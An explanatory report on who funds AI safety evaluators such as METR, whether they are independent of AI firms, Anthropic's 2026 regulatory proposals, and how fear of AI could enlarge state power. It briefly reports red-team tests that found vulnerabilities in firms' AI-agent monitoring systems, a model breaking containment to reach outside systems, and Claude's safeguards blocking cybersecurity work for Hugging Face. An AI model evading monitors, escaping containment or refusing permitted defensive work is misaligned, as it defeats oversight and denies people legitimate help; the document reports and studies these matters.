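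## Who pays for AI safety work, and is it independent of the firms?

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were early investors in Anthropic and are major funders of AI safety work. Their giving became a political issue in September 2026, when Amodei named METR as the kind of group that should place evaluators inside AI firms. In a post that Townhall quotes, Sacks replied, "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff."

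### Where the money comes from

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, give through their foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund directs much of Tallinn's giving. Moskovitz and Tallinn are among the donors influenced by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put large sums into studying AI risks.

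Epoch AI's *Our funding* gives a date and an amount for almost every large grant. METR publishes less detail. Its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced $17 million, and its *Updates* gives a total for its latest fundraising. The figure for Tallinn's gift to METR comes from Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, which copies the fund's own table.

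| Recipient | Source of the money | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED | October 2024 | about $17 million |
| METR | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $120,000, plus a matching pledge of $428,000 |
| METR | All donors | six months to August 2026 | about $71 million in commitments |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | June 2022 to October 2026 | $47.8 million |
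| Epoch AI | Tallinn | January 2025 | $600,000 |
| Epoch AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund | May and October 2026 | $646,000 |

Coefficient Giving also offered roughly $40 million in 2025 for technical safety research in 21 areas, according to Longterm Wiki. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, says such groups need so much money partly because they have to hire people who might otherwise work at the AI firms.

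Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the people who can evaluate a frontier model already work at the firms. Governments pay for a smaller part of the outside work. Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office has a contract with METR for technical advice. The American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, relies on voluntary agreements with the firms and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

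Epoch has closer commercial ties to the industry than METR. It developed a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI, has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It says it insists on editorial control over anything it publishes. Sacks nevertheless made his accusation against METR, which takes no money from AI firms.

The groups that measure AI progress are also connected to one another. The British institute funds METR and relies on its time-horizon data, and Epoch and METR worked together on a software benchmark in 2025. When the three agree that progress is fast, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were fully independent.

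### METR and Anthropic's investors

Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made the financial charge in most detail. In a post of 14 September, Bass (2026) argued that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares finance a foundation that funds METR, and that METR therefore cannot afford to harm Anthropic. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote. The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos covered it in *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, but Protos did not check whether it was true.

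Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the foundation and bring him "no personal benefit". Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, or about $7.7 billion at the firm's May 2026 valuation. The shares exist, but Bass's claim that they make up most of the foundation's portfolio is harder to support. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing shows assets of $10.1 billion and doesn't name Anthropic. If the filing counted the stake at $500 million, Forbes' estimate of November 2025, the other assets would be worth $9.6 billion, and a stake of $7.7 billion would be about 45 per cent of the new total. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that the conservative site Hot Air gives for the November listing, it would be about 56 per cent. Bass also claims that many of METR's funders would go under if Anthropic did, but a foundation with more than $9 billion in other assets would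 not.

The link from the foundation to METR is the weakest part of Bass's case, and his post doesn't trace a grant. METR names many supporters, including Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. The list isn't complete, and it includes pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, so Moskovitz's money could have reached METR indirectly.

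Tallinn's 2025 gift to METR, even counting the full matching pledge, equals less than 1 per cent of what METR raised in six months of 2026.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations that employees of frontier AI firms make or direct. This contradicts Hot Air's claim in December that Anthropic has funded its own auditors. But the rules don't cover investors, so a large Anthropic shareholder who doesn't work there can give METR millions. METR also accepts what it calls a significant amount of free tokens, the units in which firms charge for using their models. It promises in its conflict-of-interest policy to disclose in each assessment any conflict it has not been able to remove.

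Sacks's point about staff has better support. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR's team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). METR has written that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this admission and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Donors have similar ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged in its conflict policy that its grant investigators often have close ties to grant recipients.

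Another problem with Bass's theory is that no finding could count against it. By his reasoning, METR is protecting the shares if it calls a model safe, and if it calls a model dangerous, it is feeding what he calls the "AI Doom Machine", which he thinks also helps Anthropic.

A fairer test of whether the donors' shares have influenced METR's findings is whether it treats Anthropic more gently than OpenAI on similar evidence. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several. These tests show no favouritism, but they are only one pair. Stronger evidence of influence would be a donor seeing a draft, or a conclusion changing after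 a donor complained.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives". The post drew 165 million views, and within days Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level AI agency. Bass presented Coxon as a product of the network that funds METR.

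A Townhall column by Erick Erickson sets out the grounds for suspicion. According to the column, Coxon had worked at Anthropic for at most four months and had taken a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022. The people behind the first three accounts to spread his post run groups that receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive 18 minutes before he posted. Parker Thayer sampled 3,500 accounts that reposted him and found that 76 per cent were foreign. Erickson discloses that Anthropic's own Claude wrote nearly all of this, so each detail needs checking before anyone relies on it.

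Even if all the details are right, they show less than the column suggests. The Journal's timing means that Coxon, or someone he told, spoke to a reporter beforehand, as people who plan a public resignation often do. Groups that campaign on AI risk would be quick to share such a post even if no one asked them to. Most X users live outside the United States, so the 76 per cent figure means little without the same figure for another post that spread as widely.

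The scholarship is the only direct financial link between Coxon and the donors, and he received it four years before he resigned. It suggests that he knew the safety movement long before he joined Anthropic, which may explain his views, but it doesn't show that anybody paid or instructed him to resign. Messages between Coxon and the donors before his announcement, or a payment afterwards, would be evidence of that, but Erickson's column mentions neither.

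The theory also requires that Anthropic's investors wanted this. Ten weeks before Anthropic listed its shares, Coxon accused it of endangering everyone's lives. CNBC was reporting at the time that the company's filing would name a backlash against AI as a risk to investors. Bass would answer that fear leads to regulation, which protects Anthropic. But an organiser who wanted that result could have chosen a messenger who didn't accuse Anthropic.

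### Dependence on access

A group that accepts no money from AI firms still can't test an unreleased model unless the firm gives it access. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warned readers not to regard these pilots as audits.

METR now has better terms. For its eleven-week assessment in 2026, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, but METR could publish its overall conclusions and state whether they depended on the redacted material. In its explanation, METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. The German site uncutnews.ch reprints the explanation in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

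On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic may remove only narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. If METR thinks a removal is unjustified, it can say so publicly, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports. These terms address Gyges's doubt, raised in September, that METR could check Anthropic at all, but not his complaint that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives.

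An evaluator that fears losing access might soften a report. One way to detect this is to compare its conclusions before the firm responded with those it published afterwards. METR made this possible in May by releasing two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The later version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, takes account of changes Anthropic planned to make to its report and includes an appendix on the differences between the two versions. It still found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Three months later Anthropic gave METR access for the longer assessment, so METR evidently didn't lose access over this criticism.

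A firm that never gives evaluators access can't receive a bad report from them. From October 2025 to early November 2026, METR's list of publications has seven reviews or tests devoted to Anthropic, three to OpenAI and none to Google, excluding its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Readers could conclude that Anthropic has the most problems, when it may only have given evaluators the most access. Hatheway adds that AI firms often deny full access to their models and training data to groups that have no relationship with them.

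METR's confidentiality rules also make pressure from firms hard for outsiders to see. Only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing, and they use code names for it, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). The same rules cover information about METR's funding and its relationships with the firms. The secrecy protects models from thieves and competitors, but it would also hide a firm's threat to cut off METR's access.

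### A shared outlook

People can share the firms' assumptions without depending on the firms for money or access. METR warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems. Transformer, the newsletter that defended the safety community against its critics in 2024, lists among its core views a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to transformative AI. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, and it promises in its *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) that funders have no part in choosing or reviewing its stories. That policy can protect reporters from donors' interference, but it doesn't change the beliefs they already share with donors.

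These beliefs spread partly because people move between jobs. In June 2026, Hashim wrote in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that AI firms were hiring the economists and philosophers best placed to criticise them. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times the median salary of an American professor in philosophy, politics or economics. The firms also offered a close view of the newest models, which universities could not.

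A shared outlook probably has its largest effect on which questions people study. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that governments and companies built the safety agenda with little help from the scholars who had spent a decade on fairness and accountability. He gives the example of an AI system that rejects a job applicant for reasons correlated with race. The system could pass as safe because it hasn't malfunctioned or been hacked, yet the applicant never learns why she was rejected. None of the titles on METR's list, which goes back to June 2023, is about discrimination. A legislator who consulted only METR would therefore learn nothing about this kind of harm, even if METR's results are correct.

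Deepak P's evidence that safety talk changed European law is weaker. He compares the AI Act's 2021 draft with a December 2023 press release, which can omit a concern that the law keeps. His complaint that transparency hardly comes up in the safety debate is also out of date, because METR and others have since pressed firms to disclose more about risk. They have less often asked for explanations of each decision an AI system makes about a person, which is what he wanted most.

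Giving the same data to people with different outlooks could show whether a researcher's outlook has changed a finding. For example, Ramez Naam, who doubts that AI is speeding up real work as much as the tests imply, could analyse METR's unredacted evidence from Anthropic and publish his own estimate. A weaker check is to compare the finding with forecasts made before the data came in. The doubling METR found passes this check, because one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, Zvi reports. METR's staff also disagreed among themselves about the evidence, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

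Some criticism of the AI safety community comes from publications funded by its donors. In December 2025 Transformer ran an article by Celia Ford on the dangers of AI safety's insularity and announced it in *The problem with DeepSeek*.

### Findings against the firms

METR's critical findings are the best reply to the charge that it works for Anthropic, but some are stronger evidence of independence than others. The finding that Anthropic's research had doubled in speed sounded alarming, but it may have pleased people who were about to buy the company's shares. The findings of security holes in Anthropic's monitoring and a failed argument in its risk report are stronger evidence because they had no such appeal to investors.

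The November assessment included one conclusion that could cost Anthropic money. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that the firm had promised stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time AI doubled the speed of its research. Two weeks before the share listing, METR's Ajeya Cotra read her colleagues' report and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold.

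Safety advocates also oppose Anthropic on policy. Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about the company, including its weakened safety policy and its draft of a federal bill that would displace parts of state law. Amodei answered him at length, and Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted some of his points and rejected others. If safety advocates were simply promoting Anthropic's interests, they would have had little reason to attack a bill it drafted.

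These examples make it hard to argue that Anthropic controls METR or the wider movement, but they are weaker evidence about evaluators whose agreements give them less independence. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews for Anthropic and needs the firm's permission to publish them. If Anthropic refused permission for an unfavourable review, the public might never learn of it.

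## Would the rules AI firms proposed in 2026 protect those firms?

A rule can protect an established firm through its details: which developers it binds, who pays for the tests, and who can stop a model. Anthropic set out such details three times in 2026, in a June framework, an October draft bill and a November essay by Amodei. The three texts differ on some of the most important points.

### What the firms proposed

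Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, would bind only developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, publish a risk report every six months and submit it to an independent evaluator. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration as his template. He argued that frontier models should pass technical tests and that the government should be able to stop or reverse the release of any that fail.

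On 9 September OpenAI asked for binding national rules, and three days later Amodei called for outside evaluators and a slower pace. He proposed that firms in democratic countries agree among themselves on how to limit the pace, and acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

His November essay proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, licensed testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successor, and capability limits tied to safety. They would apply to frontier firms but not smaller ones, according to Diario TI. Within hours, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's own plan, which relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves and gives the government no specific role.

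| | Framework (June) | Draft bill (October) | Amodei's principles (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Independent evaluators, ideally with public or pooled funding | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department; developers may pay them | Government agencies or testers they license, plus evaluators inside the firm |
| Who can stop a model | An agency, perhaps only through a court | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regulators, under a clear procedure |
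| State laws | Only a strong federal law may displace them, and narrowly | Federal law replaces state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |
| Liability for harm | Continues; compliance gives no immunity | Continues under state common law | Continues, based on fault |

### Four firms at the threshold

The four firms below are invented, but they show whom the June thresholds would catch.

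| Firm | Training compute (FLOP) | AI revenue | Research spending | Does the framework bind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10^27 | $50 billion | $20 billion | Yes |
| Firm just above the line | 2 × 10^25 | $600 million | $400 million | Yes |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^25 | $50 million | $200 million | No |
| Chinese open-weight developer | 10^26 | $300 million | $1.2 billion | Yes, if American law can reach it |

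The start-up is exempt because of the money conditions, even though its models are as large as the second firm's. A compute threshold alone would cover many small companies, because 10^25 operations no longer cost very much. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to complete them, which at $2 an hour comes to about $14 million. The prediction in Townhall that start-ups would fail a test of model size therefore doesn't apply to Anthropic's proposal.

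The rules would be hardest on a firm just above the revenue threshold. The hypothetical $20 million audit described earlier would take 3.3 per cent of its revenue, compared with 0.04 per cent of the leading firm's. If a firm's revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million, the audit costs as much as the entire increase, so the firm might hold back its growth or sell itself to a larger rival. Congress could avoid this sudden jump in costs by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

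A newcomer with a real chance of catching the leaders would soon lose its exemption, since it would probably spend more than $1 billion a year on research before it had much revenue. But the audit would add at most 2 per cent to its research budget, which is unlikely to stop it. Anthropic has also changed the cutoff in favour of smaller firms. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, and a firm that wanted to burden small competitors would have kept that lower figure.

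Anthropic does have an advantage over rivals of its own size, because much of the framework would turn its existing practices into law.

### The five principles

A firm would have to produce a risk assessment when it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as when it releases one. The firm would write the assessment and pay for it, but the cost is small compared with the cost of training, so the requirement would keep few, if any, firms out of the market. It is more likely to achieve too little. Zvi doubts that a law could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic itself has written one safety document to satisfy California's SB 53 and uses another in practice.

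Licensed testing has more force. Agencies or the testers they license would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could stop a release, a training run or internal use. Anthropic would be subject to this power just as its rivals would be, and its June framework would require the agency to treat equally capable models alike. A shortage of testers could still favour the largest firms. If the government licensed three organisations and each review took a month, a newcomer at the back of the queue could wait several months and lose any lead it had, while firms the testers already knew went ahead.

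Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks don't hire their supervisors, and Anthropic has so far picked its own evaluators. According to The American Conservative, it has hired the consultancy Accenture as one of them for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator paid $200 million a year has a strong reason to please its client, which is a more direct conflict of interest than METR's links to Anthropic's investors. Under a remedy in Anthropic's own framework, evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer, and the government could rate them and assign the best ones to developers at random.

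The waiting period is the principle most likely to affect how the firms rank against each other. A firm could not use a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models, except for safety work, for 60 to 90 days or longer if a qualified agency decided so. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. Critics worry that the wait would preserve the current ranking, with Anthropic near the top.

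The wait would freeze the ranking of firms only if it applied to any model that is much better than its maker's last one. Suppose the leader is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the wait is 75 days. Under that rule, both firms lose the same time and the lead stays at three months. If the wait instead applies only to models that advance the industry's frontier, as Anthropic's own 14-day rule does, the leader has to wait, but the rival, whose next model only matches the leader's, doesn't. The leader could then lose up to two and a half months of its lead in one generation, though probably less, because its staff could go on working with older models.

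Either way, a waiting period would bind firms that let evaluators inside and do little to constrain firms that kept them out. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training an AI model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests for a similar reason, because nobody could detect them from a distance.

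Capability limits would let regulators stop firms from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Amodei prefers them to caps on computing power and would have a qualified agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, set them. He doesn't propose specific thresholds. Such limits favour firms with strong safety teams, which is partly their purpose. They would also shield one company from competition if the agency lacked experts and adopted that company's tests as the standard. A shared measure of capability would make that harder, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's suggestion of one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

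### Sacks and the cartel

The exemption for small firms doesn't answer Sacks's main charge, because a cartel needs only the major firms in a market. He accused Amodei and Altman of "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel". The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan to one that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression. Swope wanted to create trade associations to keep prices high, and he also left out small companies. His plan helped inspire the National Recovery Administration, under which industries drew up codes that limited competition.

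A cartel of AI firms could profit without raising prices. Suppose two firms each spend $10 billion a year on their next model, mainly to keep up with each other. If both cut this to $6 billion, neither loses customers to the other, and each saves $4 billion. If only one cuts, it falls behind. They therefore need an agreement or a law to cut together, but American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety and wrote that it would help if the government mediated them.

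Leading firms have the most to gain from this kind of arrangement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead and had just had two profitable quarters when Amodei proposed slowing the race. Karpf thinks the race is dangerous and supports regulation, but objects to letting the industry police itself.

Like Sacks, safety advocates say that slowing down alone would hurt a firm too much, but that all firms could slow down together. An agreement to reduce danger would look at first like an agreement to save money, so firms' desire to coordinate doesn't show which they intend. How they use the extra time would be better evidence. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety work when it delayed its next model. If firms under a speed limit cut their total spending and added nothing to safety, Sacks's account would look much stronger.

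Sacks is right that a firm needs no antitrust waiver to slow down by itself, as Anthropic's delay showed. Amodei replies that one firm that refuses to comply could still endanger the public. This is a reason for a binding law, which needs less antitrust relief than a private pact does. If Congress or an agency sets the pace after public debate, the firms don't need to agree on one among themselves. The November principles resemble a cartel less than the September call for coordination did. OpenAI's plan of 30 November comes closest to what antitrust law exists to prevent, because companies would agree on the standards and the government would have no particular task.

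Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues instead that embedded evaluators, a constraint Anthropic imposes on itself, become a competitive advantage once the state extends the requirement to competitors. But if only Anthropic accepts evaluators, it is at a disadvantage, and a law that binds every firm merely removes that disadvantage. Anthropic gains an advantage only if compliance burdens its rivals more. That may be true of firms with no evaluators yet, but not of OpenAI, which has also promised to admit them.

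The American Conservative also notes that railway cartels lobbied for published rates because open prices let them catch members who secretly gave discounts. Embedded evaluators could similarly help AI firms catch rivals that break an agreement on pace, and Amodei calls evaluators the key to verifying any pacing commitment. But under the June framework, evaluators may not disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. A firm would learn whether its rival was keeping safety promises, which is much less useful to a cartel than knowing the rival's prices.

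The framework contains two requests for legal relief: an antitrust exemption for sharing intelligence about biological and similar weapons, and a safe harbour for AI developers that share research on defence, including defences against distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger model's outputs). The second request deserves more suspicion than it has received. Distillation can produce a capable model without the original's safeguards, so there is a safety reason to prevent it. But it can also help cheaper competitors catch up, so leading firms that pool their defences would protect their prices as well as the public.

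### Open-weight models

Anthropic's framework doesn't mention open-weight models, and several of its provisions make little sense for them. A developer that publishes its weights can't protect them from theft, and it can't comply with an agency's order to restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded. Under the waiting period, a developer that publishes a model has to wait 60 days to use it for research, while any exempt competitor can start the next day. A law could prevent this by making developers wait before publishing, but that would burden open developers more than closed ones.

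Capability limits would be the hardest rule for developers of open models to meet. A closed firm can show a regulator that its model refuses to help with a cyberattack and that it monitors users. But anyone with an open model's weights can remove the refusals, and nobody monitors use on a private machine. Above some level of capability, an open model might never qualify for release, however careful its developer was. Meta spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI, so the framework would cover it if it trained large enough open models. Townhall's claim that Meta's open models have the most to lose is therefore much more plausible than its claim about start-ups.

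Open models can also help people defend against cyberattacks. According to The American Conservative, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the July attack because Claude's safeguards restrict cybersecurity work, so it used GLM, a Chinese open model. A regulator that counted only the harm an open model could do would overlook this benefit. A fairer test would measure how much danger the model adds beyond that of models people can already download.

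The outcome for the Chinese developer in the table depends on enforcement. If American officials can't make it accept an evaluator, it pays nothing while its American competitors pay the full cost, so the rule hurts the firms that proposed it. But the framework would also let the agency prohibit a developer that breaks the rules from deploying further models. Officials could use this power to stop American cloud companies from offering any Chinese model that no approved evaluator had examined. The rule would then keep Anthropic's and OpenAI's cheapest competitors out of much of the American market, even though its text treats all countries alike.

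Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips and limits on Chinese use of data centres abroad. These measures would hold back Chinese developers more directly than any of his five principles. They have a national security purpose, but they would also help Anthropic commercially, and a small-firm exemption at home does not offset that benefit.

### The draft bill

In October Politico obtained a bill that Anthropic's staff had shared with congressional offices. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports its terms. The government could stop a model only if the model posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from certain causes, such as a cyberattack. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge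 in Washington, and no other federal body could halt a model by itself. The department would also have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough, according to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026).

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill put the June framework's proposals into law, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports. But the bill was weaker than the framework on several points. The framework had discussed licensing evaluators and paying them from public or pooled funds, while the bill only required evaluators to register and let developers pay them directly. The framework had also opposed federal preemption unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures, but the bill displaced state rules without meeting that condition.

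Zvi collects reactions to the bill in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic before, said the bill would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model, because it would stop states from suspending one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than its rivals had. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July that would license evaluators and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders. Without licensing, he warned, auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

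Anthropic may have had a reason besides profit for limiting the government's power. Bullock noted that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse broad authority to shut models down, and the federal government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. This risk would explain the role for judges, but not why states should lose their powers or why developers should pay their own evaluators.

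Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended Anthropic's draft bill in a statement that Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said that Anthropic would revise the preemption clauses and was still considering how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. He added that the danger thresholds came from California law and that the bill would make firms report any model that broke containment and reached outside systems. By Cimino's account, firms would have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but Zvi says the thresholds would have excluded it.

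The draft is better evidence of capture than anything in Amodei's essays, but it is evidence of the kind in which industry weakens the rules, not the kind Stigler described, in which rules keep newcomers out. Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Bullock still argued, according to Diario TI, that Anthropic was lobbying for minimal oversight, whatever its essays proposed. The bill Anthropic supports in the new Congress will show whether Amodei's or Bullock's account describes the company's policy.

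Others find even the November principles too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. A firm seeking protection would be unlikely to prefer a ban on its most ambitious product, so Amodei's opposition to such a ban reveals little about his motives.

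### Which provisions matter most

How evaluators are chosen probably matters more than the size threshold. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, every other safeguard depends on the judgement of someone who wants the contract renewed. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would largely solve this, and Anthropic has already suggested both. If it supported a bill that left them out, that would be a bad sign.

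Under the June framework, each developer writes its own safety framework and certifies that it has followed it. This suits firms that already have one, and it lets a careless firm set itself lenient rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the October draft for this and wants the government to set compulsory standards. Government standards would be harder for any one firm to shape if the agency had staff who could judge companies' technical claims.

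The framework proposes a yearly review of the thresholds, which could improve safety or protect the leading firms. As training gets cheaper, smaller firms will be able to build dangerous models, and the agency may need to cover them. The leading firms would then have both a safety argument and a commercial interest in lowering the thresholds. If the agency had to publish its reasons and evidence for each change, outsiders could at least check whether the danger justified it.

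### Liability as an alternative

Free-market critics often prefer liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes. Townhall's column argues that an audit costs every firm about the same, while liability grows with a product's effects, so a start-up with few users would face little liability. The column treated the absence of liability from Amodei's September essay as a sign of capture. But the June framework had already said that compliance should not give firms immunity, and in November Amodei wrote that regulation should not weaken existing liability.

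Amodei did not ask for more liability either. He would hold firms responsible when they fail to take reasonable care, so a victim would have to prove carelessness. Under strict liability, which American law applies to some defective products, the maker can owe compensation even if it was careful. That would cost the leading firms more, and a critic could test Amodei's sincerity by asking whether he would accept it.

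Liability does little to restrain a firm that couldn't pay for the damage it caused. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, which is an expected harm of $100 million. A company worth $1 trillion would have to pay the full $10 billion, so it has reason to spend up to $100 million on prevention. A start-up worth $200 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $2 million and it has no financial reason to spend more than $2 million on prevention. Congress could require such firms to carry insurance, but the premium would be another cost that burdens small companies most.

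Victims would also struggle to show who was at fault when a criminal had altered another company's open model, and no payment can repair a catastrophe. Courts can sometimes act before harm occurs. Eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked a court to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist. If federal law took that power away, liability would offer little more than compensation afterwards. Zvi and Amodei both conclude that liability is necessary but not enough. They are right about the largest dangers, but for ordinary harms from a start-up's product, liability may be enough without an audit.

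## How could talk of AI danger enlarge the power of the state?

A law that restrains AI firms gives officials power over those firms, and sometimes over the people who use their products. Critics on the right and the left fear that talk of catastrophe will lead the public to grant more of this power than the danger warrants. But since 2025 politicians have also used fear of a foreign rival to justify dropping safety rules, so the effect of alarming language depends largely on what people come to fear.

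### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Road crashes killed about 42,000 Americans in 2001 and the attacks of 11 September killed about 3,000, but only the attacks led Congress to give the government sweeping new surveillance powers. Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed in a 1998 book, tries to explain such differences in response.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) summarises securitization theory and applies it to American writing on AI. In the theory, a speaker with enough authority to be heard claims that something threatens the survival of a thing they value, usually the nation, and that ordinary politics is too slow to save it. An audience of voters, legislators or officials accepts or rejects the claim. If they accept it, the government can take measures that people would normally refuse,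 such as acting in secret or setting aside established rules. The theory doesn't address whether the danger is real, and an audience can accept a false claim or reject a true one.

Alarming language does not always lead to exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish the language of threats from the language of risks. Speakers using the first name an enemy and call for defence, while those using the second describe conditions that could cause harm and call for precautions such as safety margins. The researchers coded 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and the media, then counted how often themes occurred together. Mentions of an adversary overlapped with militarisation 18 times and with regulation once, while mentions of catastrophe overlapped with regulation 19 times and never with militarisation.

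These counts suggest that people who talk about catastrophe tend to want rules and those who talk about enemies tend to want weapons. But the sample is small and covers only what people wrote, not what governments did afterwards.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 mostly discussed AI in terms of risk and regulation, but also treated it as an exceptional problem and invoked national security. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make developers report their largest training runs. So the government did use an emergency power after the warnings of 2023, but only to require reports from a few companies.

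### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

A speaker can also present a danger as a threat to all of humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritisation. In 2023 the political scientist Nathan Sears examined attempts to do this for dangers ranging from nuclear weapons to biodiversity loss. He found that such attempts usually fail when the great powers see the danger as part of their rivalry. In the 1940s, for example, scientists wanted international control of atomic energy, but governments feared losing an arms race more than they feared the weapons. Attempts to protect the ozone layer and to ban biological weapons were more successful.

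The powers a state acquires depend partly on which danger it wants to guard against. A government trying to protect its nation from a rival has reason to build AI quickly and in secret, while one trying to protect humanity from AI has reason to accept limits on itself, as long as others accept them too, and to let inspectors check that it complies.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "a matter of national security" and that the United States must win the race to build it. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and produce superintelligence within a few years. He thought whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage. He also thought the AI firms were too careless to keep their models from Chinese spies, and expected the American government to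 run its own project.

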